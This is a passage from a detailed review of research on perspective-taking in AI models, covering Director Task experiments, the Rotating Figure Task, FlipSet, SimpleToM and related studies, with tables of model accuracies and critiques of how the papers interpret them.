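For each wrong answer that named a valid cell, the appendix plots its distance and direction from the right cell. It does not report how many of these answers named the cell holding the hidden competitor, and that number can't be worked out from accuracy alone, as the example of the invented followers Anna and Ben showed.

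We can still infer a good deal about o3. It was right on 98% of trials without a hidden match and 59% of trials with one, and the obvious explanation is that it chose the hidden object on many of the trials it got wrong. On trials with a hidden match, it was wrong 28% of the time when a plain description such as "red book" fitted both objects equally well, and 46% of the time when the request included a size word that made the hidden object the better fit. We would expect a difference in this direction from a follower influenced by both its own view and the director's.

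GPT-4o, by contrast, was wrong on 39% of trials even when no hidden object fitted the request, so many of its errors must have been of some other kind. The plots also suggest this. A hidden object that is a better match for "topmost" must be in a higher row than the correct answer, yet Prunty and colleagues report that most errors on "topmost" and "bottommost" requests were to the left and right of the correct cell. A cell can be both higher and to one side, so this doesn't rule out hidden competitors, but one would expect a different pattern if they explained nearly all the errors.

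One possible explanation is that GPT-4o sometimes found the right object but counted the columns from the director's side, answering B3 instead of C3. This would also explain why, with nothing relevant hidden, GPT-4o got 86% of the vertical requests right when they contained "from your point of view" but 62% when they contained "from my point of view", although the phrase doesn't change which object is topmost.

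### The director's left and right

On horizontal requests the phrase does matter. These are the results when no hidden object fitted:

| Model | "Leftmost" or "rightmost", your point of view | "Leftmost" or "rightmost", my point of view |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 97% | 97% |
| o4-mini | 95% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 57% | 29% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 53% | 1% |

o4-mini could obviously find the rightmost object, and it went wrong when "rightmost" meant the director's right. The plots show where the errors went. Asked for the rightmost object from the director's side, every model except o3 often chose one far to the right of the correct cell, as if the request had been about its own right. These choices are egocentric in the everyday sense, even though the director could see the objects.

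Average accuracy was 9% on trials that required the reversal and also had a hidden match. The paper's regression coefficients imply accuracies of about 25% for o3, 12% for GPT-4o, 6% for o4-mini and 3% for GPT-4o-mini. Prunty and colleagues describe all four as approaching floor, which slightly understates o3's accuracy, since a random choice among the 16 cells would be right 6% of the time. But a random choice among the four matching items in the example trial would be right 25% of the time, about the same as o3.

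o3's result is surprising because it handled the reversal almost perfectly on its own. With a vertical request and a hidden match, it was right 51% of the time. If the two difficulties were independent, it should have managed about 49% on trials that had both. It managed half that, so dealing with one difficulty seems to have made the other harder.

### Level 1 or Level 2?

Prunty and colleagues conclude that the models have "pronounced deficits in Level 2" perspective-taking, which they say requires the model to inhibit its own perspective. That label fits the left–right trials, where the model must work out how the layout looks from the other side, but the blocked cells, like the closed slot in the candle trial, involve only Level 1 by the paper's own definition.

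Psychologists, too, usually class the standard Director Task as a measure of Level 1 perspective-taking. *You ≠ me* and *Dissociating Profiles of Social Cognitive Disturbances Between Mixed Personality and Anxiety Disorder* both use it this way.

A follower has to set aside an object that is in plain view, which is harder than just reporting what someone sees. This is the argument for the paper's label, but the difficulty lies in *using* the director's view and arises at either level of perspective-taking. In Legg and colleagues' study, the level made no reliable difference to people's errors.

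The choice of label affects what one would try to fix. o3 got 97% on the requests that needed Level 2, but 51% on vertical requests that needed only Level 1 and had a hidden match. It could work out how things look from elsewhere, at least for a partner directly opposite, but the hidden object still influenced its choice. Better spatial reasoning might not fix that.

### The rotating figure

In a second experiment, the Rotating Figure Task, Prunty and colleagues asked models directly what a person sees, with no request to carry out. This helps to separate working out what someone sees from using that information to follow a request. The model is shown an overhead view of a person in a room with a symbol on the floor, such as a 6 that looks like a 9 from the other side. The person can face in any direction, which an arrow indicates. The researchers added the arrow because models in a pilot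 study had trouble telling which way the figure faced.

The table shows how often o4-mini was right at different angles between its view and the figure's.

| Question | 0–45° | 45–90° | 90–135° | 135–180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the person see the symbol? (Level 1) | 99% | 81% | 83% | 98% |
| What symbol does the person see? (Level 2) | 45% | 28% | 32% | 57% |
| Is it on the person's left or right? (Level 2) | 87% | 67% | 63% | 80% |
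| What symbol is on the person's left (or right)? (both) | 80% | 47% | 25% | 28% |

In the first three rows, accuracy is highest when the two views are nearly the same or nearly opposite, and lower in between. People, by contrast, find Level 2 questions harder as the angle grows, so the opposite view is the hardest for them. Prunty and colleagues suggest that the models rely on a shortcut, such as swapping left and right or turning a 6 into a 9, which works only for someone directly opposite. *Failures in Perspective-taking of Multimodal AI Systems* (Leonard, Woodard and Murray, 2024) reports a similar pattern. When prompted to reason step by step, GPT-4o succeeded at 180° but still failed at intermediate angles.

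The shortcut of reversing left and right would be enough for the Director Task, where the partners always face each other. o4-mini seems to have been able to do this, since it gave the correct side for 80% of figures facing roughly the opposite way. Yet it answered only 19% of the director's left–right requests correctly. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because guessing gives 50% on a left-or-right question and far less on a grid. But 19% is also far below the 95% that o4-mini reached on the same kind of grid when it could use its own left and right. So o4-mini usually didn't reverse left and right when it also had to find an object, even though it usually could when that was all the question required.

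o3's answers about what the figure could see were right between 75% and 79% of the time at every angle, where guessing would give 50%. Judging visibility from a picture was therefore not trivial for these models, and in the picture grids some errors may have begun there. In the text grids they can't have.

### Minifigures and a plush monkey

In *Beyond Recognition*, Góral, Ziarko and colleagues (2025) built 144 scenes, each with one LEGO minifigure and one object, and asked nine models seven questions about each scene. The models mostly named and counted the things in the scene correctly. When asked whether the figure could see the object, GPT-4o was right 87.5% of the time and the other eight models between 39% and 59%. Always answering "yes" would score 50%. When asked where the object was from the figure's point of view, GPT-4o scored 59% and the others between 20% and 40%.

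A model can answer the first of these questions by combining where the object is with which way the figure faces. The models were good at locating the object but poor at judging the facing direction, so Góral and colleagues gave them the direction in the prompt. Accuracy barely improved. Like the text grids, this suggests that a model can have the information it needs and still fail to combine it. The test may understate what the models could do, though, because a limit of 128 tokens (roughly 100 words) left little room for reasoning. Some wrong answers were also unrelated to perspective, such as the 39 of 144 visibility questions that Claude 3 Sonnet lost by objecting that a toy can't really see.

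*Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts each kind of error, which the Director Task results do not. Its test, FlipSet, shows a card with a string such as "81" and a plush monkey on the other side, and asks what the monkey sees. The four options are the right answer ("18"), the string as seen from the camera ("81"), a lookalike ("78") and an unrelated string ("87"). A model that guessed at random would be right 25% of the time.

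The 103 openly available models averaged 9% correct, and the best reached 34%. They chose the camera's view in 76% of all answers, which accounts for about 83% of their errors. The abstract gives roughly 76% as the share of *errors*, but the categories add up to 100% only if it is a share of all answers. Guessing would spread errors evenly over the three wrong options, so these models were clearly biased toward the camera's view.

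To find out why, Wang, Li and colleagues gave 24 of the models two simpler questions about the same pictures. The models recognised that the monkey's view differed from the camera's 90% of the time. They rotated the string correctly 26% of the time when they didn't have to consider the monkey, and solved the full task 10% of the time. The researchers concluded that the models fail because they can't combine the two skills. But 26% is about what guessing would give, so the average model showed little skill at rotation to begin with. The explanation fits a few stronger models better. Qwen2.5-VL-72B always recognised that the views differed and got 51% of the rotations right, but solved only 34% of the full problems.

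The answer key also doesn't match the scene the paper describes. The card stands upright and the monkey faces its back, so the monkey would see a blank card or, if the card were see-through, mirror writing in which "d" became "b". The answer key has "p", which is what someone across a table would see if the card lay flat. The models' preference for the camera's view is too strong to dismiss, but their low accuracy may partly reflect this error.

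The preference can also change with training. In *Cognitively-Inspired Tokens Overcome Egocentric Bias in Multimodal Models*, Leonard and Murray (2026) found that LLaVA-1.5-13B, a small open model, failed every item in their test where the figure's view differed from the camera's. They then added tokens to its vocabulary for the position of a figure's body and the direction it faced, and trained the model to use them. After training, it got 95% to 100% of those items right, depending on the version. On the matching items from Góral and colleagues' scenes, its score rose from 27% to between 66% and 78%.

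Before the extra training, parts of the model already responded differently depending on which way the figure faced, so the model had some of the information but didn't use it in its answers. Training on the same information in ordinary words also helped, though less on these two tests. These results concern Level 2 questions about a single figure. Leonard and Murray did not test whether a model trained this way would also ignore a hidden object when someone asks for "the largest star".

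## August 2026: Models that report the director's view but pick the hidden block

In the picture grids, Prunty and colleagues scored only the cell a model chose. In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues also asked models what the director could see in the same scenes, to find out whether they misjudged the director's view or failed to use it. They tested nine models from six companies, all newer than the four OpenAI models in the March study.

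Each model saw twelve computer-generated pictures of a small, a medium and a large block on a table, with a director on the far side. The director asks for either the largest or the smallest block. An opaque partition always hides from the director the block that best fits the request among the three the model can see, so the medium block is always correct. The blocks' colours and letter labels change between scenes, so a model can't do well just by favouring one colour or letter.

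For every scene, each model answered three separate prompts:

- The visibility prompt asked which blocks the director can see.
- The action prompt gave the director's instruction and asked which block to move.
- The combined prompt asked for the visible blocks and then for the block to move.

A model answering the action prompt therefore had no earlier visibility report to refer to. The models did not write out any reasoning. Zhang and colleagues ran each prompt three times per scene and counted the majority result, so scores are out of 12.

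| Model | Visibility prompt, correct | Action prompt, correct | Action prompt, hidden block | Combined prompt, visibility correct | Combined prompt, action correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 12 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 10 | 0 | 12 | 11 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 0 | 9 | 7 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 6 | 0 | 11 | 8 | 8 |
| Grok 4.3 | 7 | 0 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
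| Kimi K2.6 | 5 | 0 | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11 | 1 | 9 | 8 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 0 | 12 | 3 | 0 |
| **Mean** | **71.3%** | **12.0%** | **77.8%** | **63.9%** | **59.3%** |

On average, the models reported the director's view correctly in 71.3% of scenes. But when asked only for the action, they chose the correct block in 12.0% of scenes and made the egocentric error in 77.8%. When they had to answer the visibility question first, they chose correctly in 59.3%.

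In the paper, 59.3 is both the percentage of correct choices after the visibility question and, by coincidence, the gap in percentage points between 71.3% and 12.0%.

The 12.0% average comes almost entirely from one of the nine models. Gemini 3.0 Pro made 12 of the 13 correct choices, Claude Opus 4.7 made one, and the other seven models made none. A model picking blocks at random would get about three scenes right under the majority rule, so these seven were consistently choosing the wrong block, usually the hidden one, rather than guessing.

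A model could score 0 out of 12 and still have chosen correctly in one of its three attempts at every scene. Even if it failed every attempt, its true success rate on similar scenes could be as high as about 26%, because twelve scenes is a small sample.

### What changed when models answered the visibility question first

The visibility question helped some models much more than others. Gemini 3.5 Flash went from 0 to 12 correct choices, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 went from 0 to 10. Claude Opus 4.7 went only from 1 to 2, and GPT-5.4 stayed at 0. Guo and colleagues later found that, in a different version of the task, asking this question can make models choose the hidden block more often.

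The paper's abstract states that "reasoning rescues several models", but neither the main results nor the appendices include a Director Task run in which the models could reason freely before choosing. The claim is based on results from the combined prompt. An appendix attributes the improvement to chain of thought, or written intermediate steps, and the visibility report can serve as one such step. But the prompt tells the model which step to write. A model reasoning freely might never consider what the director can see, or might work out more than the prompt requires.

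The combined prompt is also the best way to find models that have the right information but don't use it, because the report and the choice are in the same reply. Claude Opus 4.7 reported the director's view correctly in 8 scenes but chose the correct block in 2. It therefore gave a correct report and a wrong choice in at least 6 scenes, which is fairly strong evidence that it failed to use the report.

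GPT-5.4, by contrast, reported the director's view correctly in 10 scenes when that was the only question, but in only 3 when it also had to choose a block. Most of its wrong choices in the combined prompt therefore came with a wrong report. GPT-5.5, Qwen, Grok and Kimi each made as many correct choices as correct reports in the combined prompt. The totals don't show whether these fell in the same scenes. If they did, these models chose the right block whenever they reported the director's view correctly, and Grok and Kimi's remaining errors came from failing to work out what the director could see.

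Sonnet made more correct choices than correct reports. This can happen because a report that leaves out the smallest block counts as wrong, but the model can still find the largest block the director sees.

### What the controls rule out

To check that the models could judge the sizes and understood the instruction, Zhang and colleagues removed the partition, so that "the largest block" meant the largest of all the blocks. They ran the controls on seven of the models, leaving out Qwen and Kimi, which were too slow. All seven got 12 out of 12 on the action prompt, so trouble judging sizes does not explain why models pick the hidden block.

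Another possibility is that the partition itself confuses the models. In a second control, the partition stayed on the table, but the director moved to the model's side, where everything was visible to both. Grok chose correctly in 11 of the 12 scenes, and the other six models did so in all 12.

A model that ignores the director would pass both controls, so they don't show why the six other models failed in the main scenes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that those failures come from difficulty with perspective-taking. That is plausible, but the study didn't test an arbitrary rule like the grey-slot one, and the models might have just as much trouble with that.

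Gemini 3.0 Pro passed both controls. A model that always took the medium block would fail them, even though it would score 12 out of 12 in the main scenes. Gemini can't have been avoiding whatever was behind a partition either, since it chose correctly when the partition was there but hid nothing from the director. Its choices changed when the director's view changed, as we would expect from a model that uses that view.

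The two Claude models also did unexpectedly badly in parts of the control where the director was on the model's side. Opus got the visibility prompt right in only 7 of 12 scenes, apparently because it still treated the partition as blocking the director's view. Sonnet chose the right block in all 12 scenes when asked only for the action, but in only 7 when asked about visibility first, perhaps because the question steered it away from the block by the partition. The same effect could explain some of Sonnet's improvement in the main scenes. If so, less of that improvement came from considering the director's view than it seems.

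Finally, Zhang and colleagues added a fourth block to test whether models failed because they had too many objects to keep track of, in which case their errors should increase. On the action prompt, Gemini 3.0 Pro stayed at 12 out of 12, Grok got 3 right, and the other five models got none. Zhang and colleagues infer that when a model acts, it represents the director's view either fully or not at all.

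This inference is too strong. A model that already gets no scenes right can't do worse when the task becomes harder, so only Gemini's result tests the effect of the number of blocks. The extra block did matter after the visibility question, when scores had room to fall. Sonnet's correct choices fell from 10 to 5, though GPT-5.5 lost only one and Gemini 3.5 Flash lost none.

### Predicting someone and acting on the prediction

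The comparison between the visibility and action prompts builds on an idea that *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested with written stories. In one story, Mary picks up a can of Pringles with mouldy chips inside in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. A model answers three questions. Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould? Will she pay for the chips or report the mould? If she paid, was that reasonable?

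The story never states that Mary can't see inside the can, so the model has to infer it. But the second and third answers follow easily from the first. Someone who doesn't know about the mould will pay for the can, and doing so is reasonable.

Language models wrote these stories, and Gu and colleagues kept only the 1,147 that three human annotators all judged valid. GPT-5 was right about the person's awareness in 98.5% of the stories, about what the person would do in 64.4%, and about whether that action was reasonable in 40.0%. Guessing would give 50% on each question.

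The order of difficulty is clear across the stronger models, but the judgement scores may exaggerate the problem. A model could take "Was that reasonable?" to ask whether buying mouldy chips is a good idea, and answer no even though it understands that Mary didn't know about the mould. The question about what she will do next is harder to misread this way, and most models still did much worse on it than on the awareness question.

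Gu and colleagues then tried to close the gap in three models. One method added a reminder to the prompt, consisting of the awareness question and the model's own answer. Another added a general instruction to think step by step.

| Model | Awareness | Behaviour: no help | Behaviour: reminder | Behaviour: step by step | Judgement: no help | Judgement: reminder | Judgement: step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
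| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 82.8% | 62.8% | 15.3% | 42.2% | 39.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 97.8% | 58.2% | 89.5% | 57.2% | 10.0% | 25.8% | 35.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 96.9% | 77.2% | 24.9% | 84.1% | 39.4% |

On the behaviour question, the reminder helped all three models far more than the instruction to think. GPT-4o's reasoning on one story suggests why. A woman carries a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside, and the model has to predict what her neighbour will do. GPT-4o reasoned about how dangerous the snake was and predicted that the neighbour would call animal control, without considering that he didn't know the snake was there. This is reason to doubt that free reasoning would have had the same effect in the Director Task as the visibility question did.

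Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, go further and argue that most theory-of-mind benchmarks for language models are "broken". They distinguish *literal* theory of mind, the ability to predict what others do, from *functional* theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to them. Tests designed for people mostly measure the literal kind. On their account, this is good enough for people because we can assume that someone who predicts another person's behaviour will also use the prediction, which we can't assume of a language model.

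Their simplest example is rock, paper, scissors against an opponent who plays the same move for 100 rounds. They measure functional theory of mind by regret, the total reward a player gives up compared with the best possible replies:

regret = Σ (*r*\*ₜ − *r*ₜ)

Here *r*\*ₜ is the reward for the best reply in round *t*, and *r*ₜ is the reward the player got. A win is worth 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Against an opponent who always plays rock, the best reply earns 1 per round and random play earns 0 on average, so a random player's regret is 1 per round.

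Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, predicted the opponent's move correctly 96.8% of the time, but its regret was 0.97 per round, about the same as if it had chosen its own moves at random. A simple program that learned from past rounds had a regret of 0.08.

A model can also act well when its reports are often wrong. A small reasoning model based on DeepSeek-R1 had a regret of only 0.07 per round against the same kind of opponent but predicted the opponent's move just 64% of the time. It would have done much worse if it had followed its own predictions. So neither a correct report nor a wrong one shows how well a model will act.

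The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) mentions a similar result from Akata and colleagues. In a game where two players do best by alternating between their preferred outcomes, GPT-4 could describe the turn-taking solution but didn't play it. According to Riemer and colleagues, GPT-4 took turns only when the prompt had it predict the other player's move first. This method resembles the combined prompt, but most of the gap remained when Riemer and colleagues tried it with open models.

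Riemer and colleagues are right that researchers should test what a model does as well as what it predicts. But they overstate the contrast with people, since adults who know what the director can see sometimes reach for the hidden candle too.

The action prompt is partly the kind of test they want, since it scores a choice that depends on someone else's view. It doesn't test whether a model can adapt to a new partner over time, because each prompt contains a single instruction and the model gets no feedback on its choice.

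### Why a smaller gap isn't always better

Zhang and colleagues summarise each model by subtracting its score on the action prompt from its score on the visibility prompt:

gap = P(correct report) − P(correct choice)

For Claude Opus 4.7, the gap is 11/12 − 1/12, or 0.83. A large gap means a model does much better at reporting the director's view than at choosing the right block. A small gap is harder to interpret. Gemini 3.0 Pro has a gap of 0 because it got everything right, but a model that got everything wrong would also have a gap of 0.

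Kimi's gap is 0.42, half that of Opus, even though Kimi chose correctly in none of the scenes. The gap is smaller only because Kimi was also worse at reporting what the director could see. If Kimi improved only at reporting, its gap would grow. The two scores therefore have to be read separately, and the gap adds little to them.

The models also received the visibility and action prompts separately. If a model reports the director's view correctly but chooses the wrong block, that could mean it had the view available and did not use it. It could equally mean that the model works out the view only when asked.

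### Can we compare the models with children?

According to the abstract, the models make the egocentric error "like children rather than adults". This comparison is based on the gap, which averages 0.59 for the models. Zhang and colleagues compare this with gaps of 0.44 for adults, 0.59 for adolescents aged 14 to 17, and 0.72 for the youngest children, aged 7 to 9, in the study by Dumontheil and colleagues.

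But Dumontheil and colleagues asked about visibility before the experiment rather than on each trial. Every participant correctly named one object the director could see and one he couldn't. Where a study had not reported a human gap, Zhang and colleagues reconstructed it from published accuracies. If passing the earlier check counts as a perfect visibility score, the human gap equals the error rate on the experimental trials, which was 44% for adults.

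The equivalent figure for the models is then their 88% error rate on the action prompt, not 59%. The youngest children's error rate was lower, at 72%. Comparing gaps makes the models look more like adolescents, but only because the models also made mistakes about what the director could see.

The models and the human participants also differed in how their scores were spread, which the average doesn't show. Dumontheil and colleagues report that their participants' accuracy varied over a range, with no split between people who did well and people who failed completely. The models did split this way on the action prompt, where one scored 12 and eight scored 0 or 1.

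The human participants also had a harder task in several respects. They searched shelves with eight objects, heard each instruction once, and had less than six seconds from the start of the instruction to respond. The models received a still picture of three blocks and had no such time limit. Only 8 of the 64 instructions in the director condition required participants to take the director's view into account, so they could easily get out of the habit of doing so. On the other hand, the experimenters had shown them the shelves from the director's side.

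Adults' scores vary widely with such details. In the version that Legg and colleagues used with opaque barriers, the average error rate was 16.7%. *The influence of prosocial priming on visual perspective taking and automatic imitation* reports that 117 of 153 participants made no errors on the critical trials they completed. If that study were the baseline, the adult gap would be close to 0, and only Gemini 3.0 Pro of the nine models would be near it.

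Zhang and colleagues also compare the models with autistic adults, using figures of 0.34 for autistic and 0.43 for non-autistic participants from *Using theory of mind to represent and take part in social interactions* (Begeer, Malle and colleagues, 2010). But the two groups did equally well in the study's communication game, so there is no good reason to treat these figures as two different profiles. Gemini's perfect score of 0 is nearest to the autistic adults only because 0.34 is closer to 0 than 0.43 is, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge is an artefact.

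The same problem affects the paper's main conclusion, which also draws on a second task. In that task, the models described short animations in which triangles seem to coax or mock each other. All nine models were closer to autistic adults in how much intention they attributed to the triangles, while eight were closer to non-autistic adults on the Director Task. Zhang and colleagues take this mismatch as evidence that the models have no single human-like profile. That may well be true, but the Director Task evidence depends on a difference of about 0.1 between two groups that performed similarly.

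Adding the younger age groups doesn't make the comparison more sensible. Opus, which reported the director's view correctly in 11 scenes, is then closest to children aged 7 to 9. Kimi, which did so in 5 scenes and never chose the right block, is still closest to the adults.

Zhang and colleagues say that they are not estimating a developmental age for any model, and the data could not support one. The human studies support only a rough comparison. When answering without written reasoning, eight of these nine models chose the hidden block in at least three quarters of the scenes, while the six-year-olds in the 2004 study by Epley and colleagues reached for the hidden object about half the time. A more precise comparison would require giving the same twelve pictures to children and adults.

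## October 2026: How the wording of the test changes the choice

In August, most models chose the right block more often when they first had to report what the director could see. In October, Guo and colleagues found the opposite in a different version of the task. When the prompt also asked which blocks the director could see, seven of nine models chose the hidden block more often. One model chose it in 92% of replies, up from 4%.

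Three of the paper's six authors had also worked on the August study, and they were now concerned about the method. If a model reports the director's view correctly but chooses the wrong block, testers usually conclude that it failed to use that information. This assumes that asking for the report doesn't change the choice. Testing this assumption requires asking for the same choice with and without the visibility question.

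### The scenes and the two requests

The 160 computer-generated scenes resemble August's. Each has three or four cubes on the table and a partition that hides the largest cube from the director. The digit painted on each cube serves as its name and is unrelated to its size.

In one scene, the partition hides block 2, the largest of the three, from the director. The director can see blocks 1 and 8, and block 1 is larger, so "the largest block" must mean block 1. Choosing block 2 is the egocentric error. A model that chooses block 8 has probably taken "largest" to mean the largest number.

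The prompt explains that the director can see a block only if nothing stands in the way, and that the model can see them all. Unlike the procedure in the original human experiments, it doesn't establish what the director knows or which blocks the director's words can refer to. Question A is the visibility question. Question B is one of two requests:

- **Meaning:** The director says "the largest block". Which number does the director mean?
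- **Move:** The director says "move the largest block". Which number will you move?

The model answers both questions in one short reply. The two prompts in each comparison are identical except for one part. Guo and colleagues asked each prompt five times per scene, for 800 replies per model. They ran the prompts being compared in the same batch, in random order, because a model's rate of hidden-block choices on the same prompt could differ by up to 8 percentage points between batches.

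Seven of the ten models came from OpenAI. The others were xAI's Grok 4.6 and two models with downloadable weights, Qwen3.8-27B and Meta's Muse Glimmer-30B. All ten reasoned at a medium setting before answering.

### What the visibility question changed

The table shows the results for the move request.

| Model | Hidden block, question absent | Hidden block, question present | Correct, question absent | Correct, question present |
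|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.0% | 13.8% | 92.9% | 79.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.0% | 13.8% | 90.6% | 81.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.6% | 91.9% | 90.8% | 6.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.8% | 82.1% | 60.3% | 7.6% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6.5% | 52.5% | 91.1% | 46.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37.3% | 78.3% | 36.0% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 24.9% | 41.8% | 64.6% | 51.4% |
| Grok 4.6 | 3.0% | 2.4% | 86.3% | 87.9% |
| Muse Glimmer-30B | 20.8% | 20.4% | 56.0% | 55.8% |

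Hidden-block choices rose by 12 to 88 points for the six GPT models and by 17 for Qwen. Guo and colleagues detected no change for Grok or Muse Glimmer. Chance can't explain even the smallest rise, which was 12 points for GPT-5.5 (95% interval 9 to 15).

The six GPT models reported the director's view correctly in 88% to 97% of replies. In one batch, GPT-5.6 Terra reported the view correctly but chose a block hidden from the director 83% of the time. Without the visibility question, Terra chose the right block 91% of the time, so the result from that batch is not clear evidence that the model can't act on what the director sees.

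Muse Glimmer, by contrast, misjudged the director's view rather than ignoring it. Its reports were correct in only 65% of replies, and in 160 of the 163 cases where it chose a hidden block, it treated that block as visible to the director in its written reasoning.

Guo and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's strongest model in the study, only prompts that included the visibility question. It made the egocentric error of choosing the hidden block in 2 of 800 replies to the move request, so the question can hardly have caused many such errors. The paper does not report how often Astra chose the correct block, so Astra may have made other errors, such as choosing the visible block with the largest number, as other models often did.

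### Explanations that the controls rule out

To test whether any extra question would change the models' choices, Guo and colleagues replaced the visibility question with "How many blocks are on the table?" In the five GPT models they tested this way, hidden-block choices changed by at most 5.4 points compared with asking no first question.

The models' visibility reports were about equally accurate with the meaning and move requests, which suggests that they did not judge the director's view less carefully when they were about to move something. The rise also appeared in the 120 scenes where the hidden block did not have the largest number, so the models were not simply going by the digits.

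A third possibility is that the visibility question draws attention to the hidden block. If so, it should also make models more likely to say that the director *means* that block. On the three GPT models that answered both requests in one batch, the question raised hidden-block choices by at most 3.6 points when the prompt asked what the director meant, compared with 49 to 88 points when it asked what the model would move. On GPT-6 Luna, the question lowered hidden-block choices from 21% to 12% for the meaning request but raised them from 37% to 78% for the move request.

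To separate the effect of having the information from that of being asked for it, Guo and colleagues then replaced the question in some prompts with a statement of which blocks the director could see. Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen chose hidden blocks 28 to 87 points more often with the question than with the statement. But the statement itself raised hidden-block choices by 21 points on GPT-6 Sol.

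The question also raised hidden-block choices when it came after the move request, by 19 to 63 points on the same three GPT models, even though the model then gave its choice before its report. The question could still affect the choice because a model reads the whole prompt and reasons about it before replying. When the question came alone in an earlier turn, the rise was 28 to 95 points.

Qwen was less consistent. Asking the visibility question in an earlier turn made it choose the hidden block less often, and so did the block-count question and the statement. Its 17-point rise is therefore weaker evidence about visibility questions in general than the larger rises on the GPT models.

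### How the models read the request

Guo and colleagues propose that the visibility question changes how a model interprets the accompanying request. When asked about its own move, the model takes "the largest block" to mean the largest in its own view. To test this, they reworded the request but kept the visibility question. The table shows how often each model chose the hidden block.

| Model | Which does the director mean? | Which does the director want you to move? | Which will you move? | Which number is on the block that you will move? |
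|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 1% | 14% | 45% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1% | 2% | 16% | 43% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8% | 15% | 91% | 92% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2% | 44% | 85% | 89% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 1% | 1% | 52% | 68% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 11% | 63% | 77% | 81% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% |

Most models chose the hidden block less often when the request mentioned what the director wanted and more often when it focused on their own move. GPT-5.5's error rate ranged from 1% to 45% across four ways of asking about the same scenes, so a single wording would be a very poor measure of how well it accounts for the director's view.

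Qwen and Muse Glimmer also return the reasoning they write before answering. Guo and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra sort these texts by the rule Qwen or Muse Glimmer had used to pick a block. Two people who didn't know the hypotheses sorted a sample of 36 texts. One agreed with Astra on all 36, and the other on 34.

For the move request, Qwen picked the largest block in its own view in 39% of its reasoning texts when the prompt included the visibility question and in 12% when it didn't. For the meaning request, it did so once in 800 texts. One text reads: "The phrasing 'the largest block' likely means the largest among all blocks".

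The question also changed the kind of mistake Qwen made. Without the question, Qwen chose the hidden block 199 times. In 114 of those cases it wrongly reasoned that the director could see the block, and it recognised that the director couldn't in only 2. With the question, Qwen chose the hidden block more often, 334 times, but in 318 of those cases it recognised that the director couldn't see it.

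This directly supports the explanation, but only for Qwen, because the GPT models return no such texts. A model's written reasoning also may not be what produced its answer.

The models may have chosen the hidden block because they thought the director knew about it, since people do ask for things they can't currently see. Qwen gave this reason in only 16 of 800 texts. For the GPT models, Guo and colleagues changed the visibility question to ask which blocks the director *knows* are on the table. All six then chose the hidden block less often, and Terra's rate fell from 92% to 6%. However, GPT-6 Sol and the two Luna models still chose it in 36% to 47% of the replies in which they had just left it out when naming the blocks the director knew about, so they can't have made those choices because they thought the director knew about it.

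### Telling the model what the director knows

In another set of prompts, Guo and colleagues added a sentence saying that the director doesn't know about the blocks out of view and therefore refers only to the visible ones. With this sentence, fewer than 1% of replies gave a correct report but still chose a hidden block. The six GPT models and Qwen chose the hidden block at most 7.9% of the time, whatever they reported. The visibility question also had much less effect. In the three GPT models tested on every combination, asking it changed hidden-block choices by between −0.9 and +3.0 points with the added sentence, compared with rises of 38 to 81 points without it.

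However, the added sentence gives the follower part of the reasoning it would otherwise have to do itself, much as the grey-slot rule and the worked torch example did in the human studies. A model that does well with the added sentence can apply a rule but may not be able to work one out.

The first half of the sentence is a better test of inference, because it states only what the director doesn't know and leaves the model to work out what the director's words mean. With this half alone, GPT-5.6 Luna gave a correct report but chose a hidden block in 16% of its replies, GPT-6 Luna in 6%, and the other four GPT models in less than 1%. Most of the models could therefore draw the conclusion from a small hint. GPT-6 Luna's figure needs some caution, because an irrelevant sentence stating that a computer program drew the picture also lowered its rate, by 13 points.

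A vaguer hint might not have worked. Gu and colleagues tested models on written stories and tried adding a general instruction to consider everyone's mental state. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting what a character would do fell from 49.5% to 47.3%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose from 67.0% to 68.9%.

The added sentence also didn't make the models reliably choose the right block. The six GPT models were correct in 53% to 96% of replies, and in most of their remaining errors they chose the visible block with the largest number. GPT-5.6 Luna made this mistake in 44% of its replies. The mistake was possible in only 95 of the 160 scenes, and Luna made it in about three-quarters of its replies to those scenes. In the other 65 scenes, the correct block also had the largest visible number, so a correct choice doesn't show whether Luna was comparing sizes or digits.

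Leaving out the visibility question sometimes worked better. Terra was correct in 91% of replies with neither the question nor the added sentence, compared with 70% with both, though these figures come from different batches.

### A different question or a failure to cooperate?

Guo and colleagues argue that the models can use the director's view, but the prompt leads them to answer a different question. They compare this with a survey experiment by Schwarz, Strack and Mai (1991), which asked people about their relationship and then about their life as a whole. When the survey introduced the two questions together, people answered the second as if it excluded the relationship, since we don't normally repeat what we have just said. In the Director Task, the visibility question has already covered the director's view, so a model may take "Which number will you move?" to be about its own view.

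This fits the difference between the meaning and move requests, and most of the results from the rewordings. It fits less well with the large effect of asking the visibility question in an earlier turn, since the two questions are then not asked together. The visibility question also raised hidden-block choices by as much as 40 points even when the request asked what the director *wanted* the model to move, which is hard to read as a request about the model's own view.

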